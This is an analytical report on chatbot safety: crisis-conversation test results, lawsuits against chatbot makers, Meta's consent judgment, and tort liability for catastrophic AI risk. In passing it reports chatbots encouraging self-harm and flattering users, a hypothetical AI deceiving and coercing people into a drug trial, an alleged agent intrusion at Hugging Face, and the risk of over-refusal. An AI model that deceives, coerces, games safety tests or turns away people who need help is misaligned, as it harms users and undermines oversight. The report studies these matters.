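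The tests differ too much to prove this. They used different prompts and graders, and most ran through OpenAI's developer API. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better. API tests also leave out crisis banners, routing to another model and human review. A more recent result favours OpenAI. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the SAFE-Teen criteria, the lowest rate of the 18 models tested, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 62.4%.

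Even the better models still have shortcomings. In Moore and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 almost never encouraged harm, but it actively discouraged harm in only 63% of the replies where it should have. In the Kirgis study, GPT-5 in the app still flattered the user almost once per reply.

### Companion chatbots and other companies

Character Technologies was the first chatbot maker that a family sued over a death, but its chatbots still do very badly in tests. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 simulated suicide-crisis conversations on live products in mid-2026. They came from Singapore's media and technology regulator and FAR.AI, a research group. The table gives the share of conversations in which a chatbot did at least five harmful things over 20 turns, such as discouraging professional help or encouraging a plan:

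| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI (three characters) | 85% to 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |

The worst of the three Character.AI characters was presented as a therapist. Character.AI and Replika provided crisis referrals less often than the general assistants (5.4% against 82.9%), though these figures may not count a banner shown outside the conversation. Both apps also became more dangerous when the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, whereas GPT-5.5's rate of seriously harmful conversations fell from 23% to 10%.

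Character Technologies responded to its lawsuits mainly by keeping under-18s out of open-ended chat. That may protect many children, but the results suggest that the chatbots themselves are still unsafe for an adult in a crisis or for a child who gets past the age check.

An OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, graded the study's conversations, which could favour GPT-5.5. Outside experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour but not how the grader applied them. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain the wide gap between Character.AI and Claude.

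Pressure on large companies also has little effect on models that anyone can download and run. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, under normal conditions, never helped a simulated deluded user do something harmful, while the smaller open models failed severely.

### Age checks and parental controls

Nobody appears to have published a trial that compares teenagers who have chatbot parental controls or age checks with similar teenagers who don't. The closest evidence is the Youth AI Safety Institute's test of alerts to parents and a report that ChatGPT's age prediction mistook 12% of minors for adults.

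The SAFE-Teen results give a rough idea of how much a perfect age check would help. On average, the 18 models failed 24.9% of the safety criteria when the user was identified as a teenager and 43.3% otherwise. If a chatbot with those averages missed 12% of teenagers, its overall failure rate for teenagers would be 0.88 × 24.9% + 0.12 × 43.3%, or about 27%. Perfect age prediction would reduce that by only about two points, because most of the failures would involve users already identified as teenagers. Commercial teenage versions have more safeguards than the researchers' instructions, so the real figures could be lower, but the comparison suggests that better age checks alone won't solve the problem.

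### What later deaths can show

If Mathias Habib's chat history confirms his father's account, ChatGPT's newer safeguards still had a serious gap when Mathias died in April 2026. The alleged conversations also resemble the failures in the tests, because much of the talk of death was philosophical.

One case, or even 33 lawsuits, can't show how often safeguards fail. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many people in a similar crisis the chatbot treated well, and those people have no reason to sue. Lawsuits also come late. Juliana Peralta's parents, for example, sued 22 months after she died. If few suits so far concern models from 2026, that may only mean that families haven't yet discovered the conversations or found a lawyer.

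### The data that would settle the question

All these tests measure what a chatbot writes, not what happens to the people who use it. To know whether a safeguard prevents deaths, researchers would need to compare suicides and hospital visits for self-harm among people who had the safeguard and similar people who did not.

If 1 in 1,000 people flagged by OpenAI's software for suicidal planning would die by suicide within a year, a trial would need about 1.5 million of them with a new safeguard and 1.5 million without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall in deaths. No university could recruit that many, but OpenAI might find them within months. Its October 2025 estimate implies that about 1.2 million users showed signs of suicidal planning each week, although many would have been the same people from week to week. A study of hospital visits for self-harm could be smaller, because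 these are much more common than suicides.

The companies hold the conversations, the flags and the dates on which each user received each safeguard. Governments hold death records, and hospitals and insurers hold records of emergency treatment. Someone would have to link these records without exposing what people wrote. This could be an independent body that receives only identities, dates and the safeguard each person had. It would be hard to justify withholding a safeguard that probably works to run a trial. But companies often introduce features gradually, and if they chose at random who got a feature first, those users could be fairly compared with the users still waiting for it.

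OpenAI could publish the actual rate of unsafe answers, broken down by model, language and length of conversation. It must already have an overall rate, because it needed one to calculate a fall of 65%.

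## When do settlements and court orders make changes last?

A court can make a company publish safety figures or keep a safeguard in place for years, but only if the case ends in an order. Most injury suits end in private settlements. Character Technologies settled its first suits privately in January 2026, while Meta accepted a public consent judgment in August.

### The Character.AI settlements

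Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five families' cases, including Megan Garcia's, and did not disclose the terms. If the terms include safety promises, outsiders can't check whether the companies keep them. Character.AI's main safeguard, the ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, had already taken effect in November 2025. As far as the public knows, the ban is only a company policy, so Character Technologies could relax it whenever the law allowed.

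Both sides had good reasons to settle privately. A trial would have exposed a dead child's messages and home life to a jury, and the families could have lost on causation or free speech. The families' lawyers earn a fee only if the client receives money. The companies avoided further discovery, a public trial record and the risk that an appeals court would set a precedent against them.

A binding safety duty mainly protects other people's children, so a family can easily give it up for a larger settlement. Suppose a company offers a family $5 million with a court-supervised duty, or $7 million without one. A family that chooses the duty gives up $2 million to protect strangers. Some families would make that choice, but few people would design a safety system that depended on it.

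Unlike a bereaved parent, a state attorney general has no child's privacy to protect, and voters may reward an official who changes how a company behaves. States also have the money to keep a case going for years.

### What Meta accepted

On 18 August 2026, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey took Meta to trial in Oakland. In all, 29 attorneys general were seeking roughly $200 billion, according to Live Science's *The Meta settlement is a start, but it's not enough*. On 26 August, after more than two years of talks, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the consent judgment the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026), and it took effect on 27 August, according to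 PPC Land (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

The judgment is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which is why some reports give a total of $18 billion. Several terms depend on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar ones. The main limits appear in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

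| Term | Meta alone | If the rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours | One hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these limits last | Five years | Up to ten years |
| Total payment | About $12 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the two-hour daily limit or the night-time block. The limit covers Facebook and Instagram combined, including any extra accounts, and a prompt appears after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling, according to Fortune (2026). Meta must also silence most notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer teenagers a non-personalised feed. It must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The judgment also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its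 safety features.

According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), rivals can meet the condition on them by settling on similar terms, by coming under a law with equivalent duties, or by complying voluntarily if someone verifies it. The condition can lapse if a similar new app attracts at least 5 million teenagers who spend 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. If Meta accepts stricter terms from one state, all the states get them within 30 days. But if a state gives a rival easier terms for comparable claims, Meta gets those terms in that state too.

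Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general will choose an independent auditor, who can examine the company's raw data, systems and internal documents and interview its staff. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to correct it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditing lasts five years, although most of Meta's duties last ten, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*.

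If Meta breaks the terms, the states can go back to court. A judge can order the company to comply and, if it still refuses, punish it for contempt. A parent can't sue Meta for breaking the judgment, but individuals and school districts keep the claims they already had.

### Are the terms weak, or do they suit Meta?

The judgment leaves Instagram's personalised feed on by default. *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design*, from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that Meta only has to remind teenagers four times a year that another feed exists. It cites internal Meta data showing that under 2% of users adopted some optional safety tools, and that parents supervised under 1% of young American users' accounts. The same figures suggest that the time limits could work well. If few parents open the settings, few will lift a default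 two-hour limit, though teenagers will have more reason to nag them about that than about a feed.

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, had hoped for more from Meta's national settlement. He told Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*, that it lacks New Mexico's ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors. The deal doesn't cover chatbots at all, a large gap given that Meta's own rules had allowed such conversations until 2025.

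In other respects the national deal is stronger than New Mexico's order. Its limit of two hours a day allows about 60 hours a month, compared with 90 in New Mexico, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The New Mexico order had no deadline, applied to only one state and faced an appeal. The states in the national deal also obtained an independent auditor, which New Mexico could not get, according to Swift's *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (2026).

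Critics doubt that the auditor will reveal much to the public, because the states have to keep the full reports confidential and publish only summaries. Arturo Béjar, a former child-safety leader at Meta who testified at the trial, wants independent measurements of the harm that teenagers experience. The deal allows for these but doesn't guarantee them, because it only requires the auditor to set or approve the measures of success. A company could meet every duty on time without making teenagers any safer, and an auditor who checked only whether the features existed would miss that. The Knight-Georgetown Institute has since published nine recommendations for the auditing. Its *Litigating Technology Design* describes them as focused on whether risks to young people measurably fall.

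The payment is also small for Meta. Spread over ten years, $17.1 billion is about $1.7 billion a year, or less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of roughly $200 billion. Fortune called it a 1% tax in its headline. Julie Scelfo of Mothers Against Media Addiction thought the sum was inadequate compared with the tobacco settlement.

Another objection is that the deal helps Meta against its competitors. If only Instagram shuts at midnight, teenagers can switch to TikTok, so they may get no more sleep and Meta loses advertising. Platformer accuses Meta of presenting this "prisoner's dilemma" as moral leadership. Meta agreed to pay about $5 billion more if its rivals face similar limits, which suggests it values equal treatment highly. Matthew Lawrence, the law professor who called the deal a Trojan horse, also told Hendrix that the deal could keep out new social networks that don't depend on holding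 people's attention. But the clause on new apps applies only to those that already keep millions of teenagers online for half an hour a day, so it seems unlikely to hurt a small network with a different business model.

Terms that suit Meta can still protect children. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that restricted teenagers move to another app. Kelly Stonelake, a former employee turned critic, agrees that one company's voluntary action is not enough. Calvert adds in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) that no side gets everything it wants from a settlement.

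A settlement can also achieve what a statute might not. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that the deal secures a framework that lawmakers had wanted but could not require. Companies have persuaded courts to block several state laws on children's use of social media, but a company is unlikely to challenge a rule it has agreed to. A critic in Lawfare objects to the deal on free-speech and privacy grounds. The time limits look like a real gain. The deal's two biggest weaknesses are that it leaves the feed unchanged and does not cover chatbots.

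### What makes an order hold

Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier settlements and orders in *Designing Technology Remedies* to advise courts on social media and chatbots. They conclude that money alone did not change entrenched practices in the tobacco, drug and e-cigarette industries, and recommend combining it with court-ordered changes. Tech Justice Law, which co-wrote the report, represents several families suing chatbot makers and so has an interest in its conclusions. But the report's recommendations are specific enough to compare with the Meta judgment and with the orders the Raines want against OpenAI.

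An order needs precise duties, because a judge must be able to tell whether the company has obeyed. Meta's six-hour deadline for answering reports meets this requirement, but the Raines' request for refusals that users cannot get around doesn't, because no developer can promise that for a language model. A judge could instead set a maximum failure rate on a test that includes indirect hints, cover stories and conversations of several hundred messages. An outside monitor would have to keep some of the questions secret, or OpenAI could train the model to pass the test without making it safer in general.

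Chapman and colleagues also recommend a monitor with the power to audit, and experiments with "universal holdouts". In these, a company keeps a small, random group of users on an older version while everyone else receives a series of changes. Comparing the two groups shows the combined effect of the changes, which a company can miss if it tests each one separately for a week or two. With a chatbot, the monitor would have to make sure the holdout group still got any safeguard that clearly worked.

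The Raines' request for quarterly audits suits chatbots because companies replace their models so often. An audit in January may cover a model that most people have stopped using by April. Testing is most useful before each new release, when the company can still delay it.

An order should also cover future products. If a court had ordered OpenAI in 2025 to fix GPT-4o, the order would have lost most of its effect when the company removed that model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The Raines asked for safeguards in ChatGPT, so the orders they requested would apply to whichever model it runs. Meta's two-hour limit is written for Facebook and Instagram, so time a teenager spends in a separate Meta chatbot app apparently wouldn't count.

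The company also needs to expect a penalty if it disobeys. In 2012, Facebook (now Meta) agreed to an FTC privacy order that required outside assessments every two years. The FTC later accused it of breaking the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The order made such a large penalty possible, although neither it nor the assessments prevented the alleged violations.

The 1998 tobacco settlement between 46 states and the largest American cigarette makers also tied the companies' yearly payments to the number of cigarettes they sell. These payments have no end date and work partly like a tax on each packet. Meta's payments don't depend on how long teenagers use Instagram, so an extra hour of use doesn't increase them. The cigarette makers also accepted limits on advertising and gave the public access to internal documents. Youth smoking then fell sharply, though higher taxes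 and public campaigns contributed. Like Meta, the cigarette makers negotiated protection from competitors, with lower payments if they lost sales to firms that had not signed.

Even a well-written order helps only if a case lasts long enough to produce it. The Raines can get the orders they requested by winning at trial or by insisting on them in a settlement. If they accept a private payment instead, the case will end without those orders.

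### Would payouts alone change a company's behaviour?

The table shows what the 33 suits in the San Francisco proceeding might cost OpenAI if it paid the same amount in each. It assumes OpenAI earns $40 billion a year, about twice the annual rate the company reported at the end of 2025.

| Assumed payout per case | Total for 33 cases | Share of a year's revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
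| $2 million | $66 million | 0.2% | 14 hours |
| $10 million | $330 million | 0.8% | 3 days |
| $50 million | $1.65 billion | 4.1% | 15 days |

OpenAI has been spending more than its revenue, so investors would in effect bear the cost. Still, only the largest of these totals would be hard for the company to ignore.

The effect of payouts on safety depends on whether a safeguard costs more than the payouts it would prevent. The proceeding grew by 21 suits in the ten months to December, or about 25 a year. At $10 million each, that is $250 million a year. A safeguard that prevented half of them would save OpenAI $125 million, or 0.3% of the assumed revenue, which would easily pay for a crisis banner and a large team of reviewers. But if a less flattering chatbot reduced revenue by 1%, OpenAI would lose $400 million a year, so on these figures it would be financially better off keeping the flattery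 and paying the families.

The calculation also leaves out injured people who never sue. If only one in ten gets compensation, the company pays for a tenth of the harm. In 1998 the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued that courts should in that case multiply the damages by ten, so that the company pays for all the harm it causes.

Punitive damages can raise the total. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation. At nine times, $10 million in compensation becomes a $100 million award, and 33 such awards total $3.3 billion, about 8% of the assumed revenue. Families are unlikely to get that much. California requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and generally allows punitive damages only in the claim the dead person could have brought, not for the family's own loss. In March 2026, the jury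 in K.G.M.'s case set punitive damages equal to her compensation.

Discovery may worry a company more than any single payout. One family's lawyers can uncover a document that strengthens every other case, and states can use it too. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, thought the evidence emerging at the Oakland trial helped push Meta to settle. A company that faces one suit can stop discovery by paying one family. A coordinated proceeding gives families more power than they would have separately, because the plaintiffs share much of the evidence and OpenAI would have to settle nearly all the cases to keep its documents out of court.

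Insurance can weaken the incentive, because a fully insured company mostly pays premiums rather than claims. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is slightly less than the cost in the middle row of the table. California forbids insurers to cover punitive damages or deliberate harm. The Raines' claim that OpenAI deliberately weakened a safeguard could therefore lead to punitive damages, but it also gives an insurer an argument for paying nothing.

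In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injuries caused by generative AI. Such exclusions give a company as rich as OpenAI more reason to be careful, because it has to pay the claims itself. A small companion-chatbot maker might go bankrupt after one large verdict, leaving little for the other families. It may also take less care, because it can't lose more than it owns. Insurers that still offer cover could help by requiring safety tests first.

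Damage to a company's reputation could cost more than the lawsuits. Losing 1% of revenue would cost OpenAI more than paying all 33 families $10 million each. But ChatGPT kept gaining users as the number of lawsuits grew. Publicity may still affect politicians, school districts and potential employees, even if most users keep using ChatGPT.

### When a company's fixes count against it

California's ban on using later safety fixes to prove negligence does not extend to strict liability, under *Ault v. International Harvester*. The plaintiff in *Ault* blamed an accident on an aluminium gearbox part in an off-road vehicle, and the maker had later switched to a stronger metal. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a defect in place to avoid helping one plaintiff, because the defect would lead to countless more lawsuits. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly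 to a chatbot with a billion users, which its maker can change for all of them at once.

The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product therefore affects whether a jury may hear about the parental controls that OpenAI launched after Adam's death. If the Raines take both strict liability and negligence claims to trial, the judge can tell jurors to consider the controls for strict liability but not for negligence, which is a hard instruction to follow.

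The federal rule is stricter because, since 1997, it has also barred plaintiffs from using later measures to prove a defective design or the need for a warning. Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court, so he can't use its later redesign of Gemini's crisis message to prove that the earlier version was defective. But the rule makes an exception when a company disputes whether a safer design was feasible, so he could use the redesign to rebut Google if it argued that a one-tap link to a hotline had been impractical.

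Neither rule protects a change made before the injury. ChatGPT already had parental controls when Mathias Habib died in April 2026, so his father can use them as evidence of what OpenAI was able to do. The next plaintiff can use each fix to argue that the company should have gone further.

Many federal courts exclude evidence of a repair but may let the jury see the company's report on what went wrong. This gives companies a reason to fix a failure quickly without recording its cause, and engineers who don't know the cause are more likely to produce a narrow patch.

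## What does this pressure cost, and which risks does it miss?

Many of the safeguards companies added after the lawsuits involve watching users more closely or refusing more of their requests. These safeguards can hurt people who are not in danger, as well as some who are.

### Privacy and the police

To tell teenagers from adults, a company has to learn something about every user. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, argues that age checks therefore threaten every American's ability to use the internet anonymously, which the Supreme Court has protected for decades. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the settlement will force Meta to surveil all its users much more.

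OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from what they discuss in their chats. Its contractor soon deletes any proof of age that users send, but a contractor can fail to protect such data. In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that hackers might have obtained photos of identity documents from about 70,000 users through a company that handled its age appeals. If ChatGPT wrongly restricted 45 million adults, as in the middle setting of the earlier example, and a third of them sent proof of age, the contractor would handle face images or documents from 15 million people.

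OpenAI faces conflicting pressures over human review of chats. Families accuse it of failing to act on alarming conversations, while two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that it misled them about who reads their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that the users' complaint concerns reviewers at outside companies. Clearer notice would answer part of that complaint, but people may not write about suicide if they expect a stranger to read the message.

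Lawsuits can also expose users' chats. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order in a copyright case requiring OpenAI to give news publishers 20 million de-identified conversations. Most of the people in those conversations had nothing to do with the dispute.

Calling the police is riskier than sending a crisis-line number. About a fifth of the people American police shot dead from 2015 to 2024 had a known mental illness, by the *Washington Post*'s count. The charity that runs the 988 line reports that fewer than 2% of its calls are connected to emergency services, because counsellors can usually calm the situation by talking. OpenAI's reviewers have to judge from text, which may be fiction or a joke.

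This objection applies more to self-harm than to violence. An adult user in crisis can choose a trusted contact, which doesn't involve the police. When a user threatens other people, failing to report it can lead to deaths, as the families in Tumbler Ridge allege it did. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in three months, which is few for a service of its size, but outsiders can't tell how many helped and how many sent officers to someone harmless.

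### People whom a cautious chatbot turns away

Many young people use chatbots for emotional support. In a survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 that McBain and colleagues published in November 2025, 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous. Of those, 93% found the advice helpful. This suggests that many would miss the advice if chatbots stopped giving it, though it doesn't prove that the advice was good, since people also tend to trust sycophantic answers.

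Some teenagers have few alternatives. In a 2024 survey by the Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention charity for LGBTQ+ young people, only 40% of respondents described their home as affirming. Alerting parents could bring help to one teenager but expose another to an angry or violent parent. OpenAI leaves the details of the chat out of its alerts, but a parent may demand to see the conversation. Adam's Law partly addresses this by letting a company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead of alerting a parent.

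Content rules can affect the same teenagers. Jackson reports that Ruane worries Meta's new duty to restrict sexual material could lead to government censorship of information about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health. A chatbot maker under similar pressure might block frank questions about contraception along with sexual role-play.

Matthew Raine asked the Senate for chatbots that never discuss suicide with minors, which would go further than the evidence supports. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues found that asking people about suicide did not significantly increase suicidal thoughts. Safety tests usually count harmful replies, but they could reward a chatbot for asking what is wrong and encouraging the person to contact someone. Nobody appears to have published how often people in distress give up after a chatbot refuses to respond.

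### The loss of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users campaigned under the slogan #Keep4o. The researcher Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign and found that people were angry mainly because they had built their work around the model or regarded it as a companion. Lai also found that the lack of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

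When OpenAI retired the restored model in February 2026, only 0.1% of users chose it each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Losing a chatbot can cause distress. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, moderators of its main user forum posted suicide-prevention resources.

It is hard to know how much weight this attachment deserves. The plaintiffs describe emotional dependence as an injury, while many of the model's users described the relationship as a benefit. Both can be right about different people, and a lonely adult who finds comfort in a chatbot hasn't necessarily been harmed by it. But an attached user may be slower than others to notice that a chatbot is reinforcing a delusion.

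The best compromise would be a chatbot that is warm without being sycophantic. OpenAI has moved towards this by letting users adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. Warmth and sycophancy may be separable, since Cheng and colleagues found that tone made little difference to people's judgements. But Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2025 that training models to sound warmer made them more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. Developers would therefore have to test for sycophancy again after changing the tone.

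A company doesn't have to keep a dangerous model running just because some customers love it. It can make the withdrawal less painful by giving notice and letting people export their conversations.

### Speech limits that nobody legislated

Kosseff calls the Meta settlement "jawboning", government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict directly. In 2025, for example, the Ninth Circuit provisionally blocked a California rule on showing like counts to minors, yet Meta agreed to hide those counts from teenagers. The settlement also covers content about gambling and "risky stunts", and turns some of Meta's own policies on drugs and eating disorders into legal duties. Kosseff fears that this could lead Meta to hide educational material on those subjects.

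Meta did agree to the terms, and Laura Marquez-Garrett of the Social Media Victims Law Center told Jackson that "Private parties can do what they want." But the plaintiffs were states, and Meta had warned that it might face liability of up to $1.4 trillion. Kosseff also cites a 2024 Supreme Court ruling in favour of the National Rifle Association, which had accused a New York regulator of threatening companies that did business with the group. The comparison isn't exact, because the states argued their claims openly before a judge, who could have rejected them. Still, the teenagers who lose access to speech did not sign the agreement, and Ruane doubts that they can challenge it.

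Some demands could affect adults even more. New Mexico asked for limits on encrypted messages. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) argues that these limits would make it easier for the government to monitor everyone's speech.

The jawboning objection is weaker when a bereaved family settles with a chatbot maker, because the family has no government power. It would matter more if the eight states suing OpenAI obtained rules about what ChatGPT may discuss. Courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, so it isn't clear which of those rules a legislature could pass. Limits on features such as notifications or session length would raise fewer problems than limits on subjects.

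### Which harms become lawsuits

Lawsuits give a company more reason to avoid harmful answers than to avoid unhelpful refusals. If a chatbot keeps talking to a teenager who asks for help and makes a terrible mistake, the family can quote the conversation in its complaint. Someone the chatbot refuses to help is unlikely to have a case. Even if a teenager dies after a refusal, the saved conversation may contain nothing that a jury would recognise as dangerous.

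Money also affects which cases reach court. Suppose a law firm spends $2 million preparing each case and keeps 40% of what the client wins. The client must win $5 million for the firm to break even, or $10 million per successful case if the firm loses half its cases. That favours cases with a death or severe injury, a detailed chat log and a defendant that can pay.

Small harms to many people don't fit this pattern. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives. If a similar effect did $50 worth of harm to each of 100 million people, the total would be $5 billion, but no single person's claim would cover the fee for an expert witness. A class action can combine small claims, but its members need similar injuries that the law recognises, and being slightly less satisfied with your social life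 probably isn't one.

Slow harms are hard to sue over for another reason. A person who gradually loses confidence in their own judgement may not notice, and years later the loss could have many other causes. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that no one would have a right to sue over AI interference in an election or the general spread of misinformation. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap. The eight states' complaints against OpenAI mention harm to critical thinking, and New Mexico used public-nuisance law to recover money for harm to a whole community.

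Pressure is harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Someone running one at home may have no account for a company to suspend and no chat logs outside their own computer. Weil thinks a court could still hold the original developer liable when somebody uses a modified version to do harm. But the developer may be abroad with no local assets, and the person who modified the model may be anonymous or poor. Pressure on OpenAI could even push some users who want a chatbot that never refuses toward these models.

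### Weil's case for liability against catastrophe

Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the same body of law could help prevent much larger disasters, such as an AI system helping terrorists build a biological weapon. Tort law covers civil claims for injury, including negligence and product liability. A developer profits from a powerful model, but other people bear much of the risk. Weil wants developers to pay for that risk so that they have a reason to reduce it.

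Ordinary negligence law does this poorly. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, but rarely whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether they followed established precautions but not whether they should have built the model at all. For advanced AI, established precautions may not be enough. Weil therefore proposes strict liability, which courts already apply to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite.

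A catastrophe could also bankrupt the developer or leave no working courts. Weil's solution is to charge for the risk earlier, through punitive damages in "near-miss" cases. One hypothetical example works as follows:

1. An AI system deceives and coerces 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million.
2. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
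3. The court awards the victims $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million each.

American courts would be unlikely to do this today. The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, far above the Supreme Court's guideline. Courts also require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of the full proposal, concedes that no precedent bases such damages on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Legislation could also require developers to buy more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, so that a cautious insurer could prevent a release.

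The proposal also depends on how often small accidents precede large ones. If a developer can pay at most M for each near miss, and n near misses occur for every catastrophe, the payments can account for a catastrophe costing up to n × M. With M at $10 billion, 1,000 near misses would account for a $10 trillion disaster, but ten would account for only $100 billion. If a danger produces no near misses first, this kind of liability provides almost no deterrent.

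Most chatbot deaths would be poor candidates for these damages, which Weil would allow only to the extent that the best ways of preventing the smaller harm also reduce the catastrophic risk. Making ChatGPT less flattering might have saved a user without making a biological attack less likely. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a better example of a warning, because containing such agents could prevent both a minor intrusion and a much more serious one.

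### Do courts act too late?

Critics object that a court sets the standard of care only after someone has been hurt. Fathom's *Do AI developers have a duty to keep* adds that judges and juries aren't experts, and that the technology will have changed by the time they decide. Adam Raine's parents have already waited more than a year for a trial, and in that time OpenAI has replaced the model he used.

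Weil replies that companies respond to the liability they expect, so a clear statute could influence them before the first verdict. A jury would also know how a particular system had failed, whereas a regulator has to estimate the danger in advance. This is a good answer for accidents after which somebody can sue, but as Weil accepts, it is less convincing for a danger that appears without warning.

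van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, had given liability a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects. Society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models, and a developer that records a danger may create evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to investigate models in advance, although Ramakrishnan also defends negligence as the main basis for liability in the courts.

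Insurance may not close the gap either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most kinds of AI accident seen so far, but not catastrophes. In a November 2026 share-sale filing, Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, a strict insurance requirement would effectively ban the most dangerous models. Weil might accept that, but a legislature might not.

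### Suing before anyone is hurt

Some plaintiffs have asked judges to restrain AI companies before harm occurs. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, sued in May 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company proved them safe. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit on 17 September because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake that federal courts require (*Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025). The judge found that the predicted harms were too speculative and that Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not make them personal. An order against OpenAI also wouldn't have stopped its rivals from offering similar systems in Hawaii. The judge let Hunt revise most of the claims, but OpenAI argued in October that the new version had the same problems, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025).

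A broader suit followed on 12 November 2026, when four non-profit groups, including the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both executives' own warnings about human extinction and incidents that have already happened, such as a false tip that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police.

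This suit avoids some of Hunt's difficulties. It names five leading developers instead of one, and California courts don't have to follow the federal rule on standing. The state's unfair competition law requires a plaintiff to have lost money or property, but the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. The four groups say they have diverted resources in this way.

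Even if the court found that the groups had standing, they would still have to show that the companies broke the law, and a judge would have to define a "new model" and justify freezing much of an industry while developers elsewhere carried on. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December. Lawyers urged caution about such suits in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

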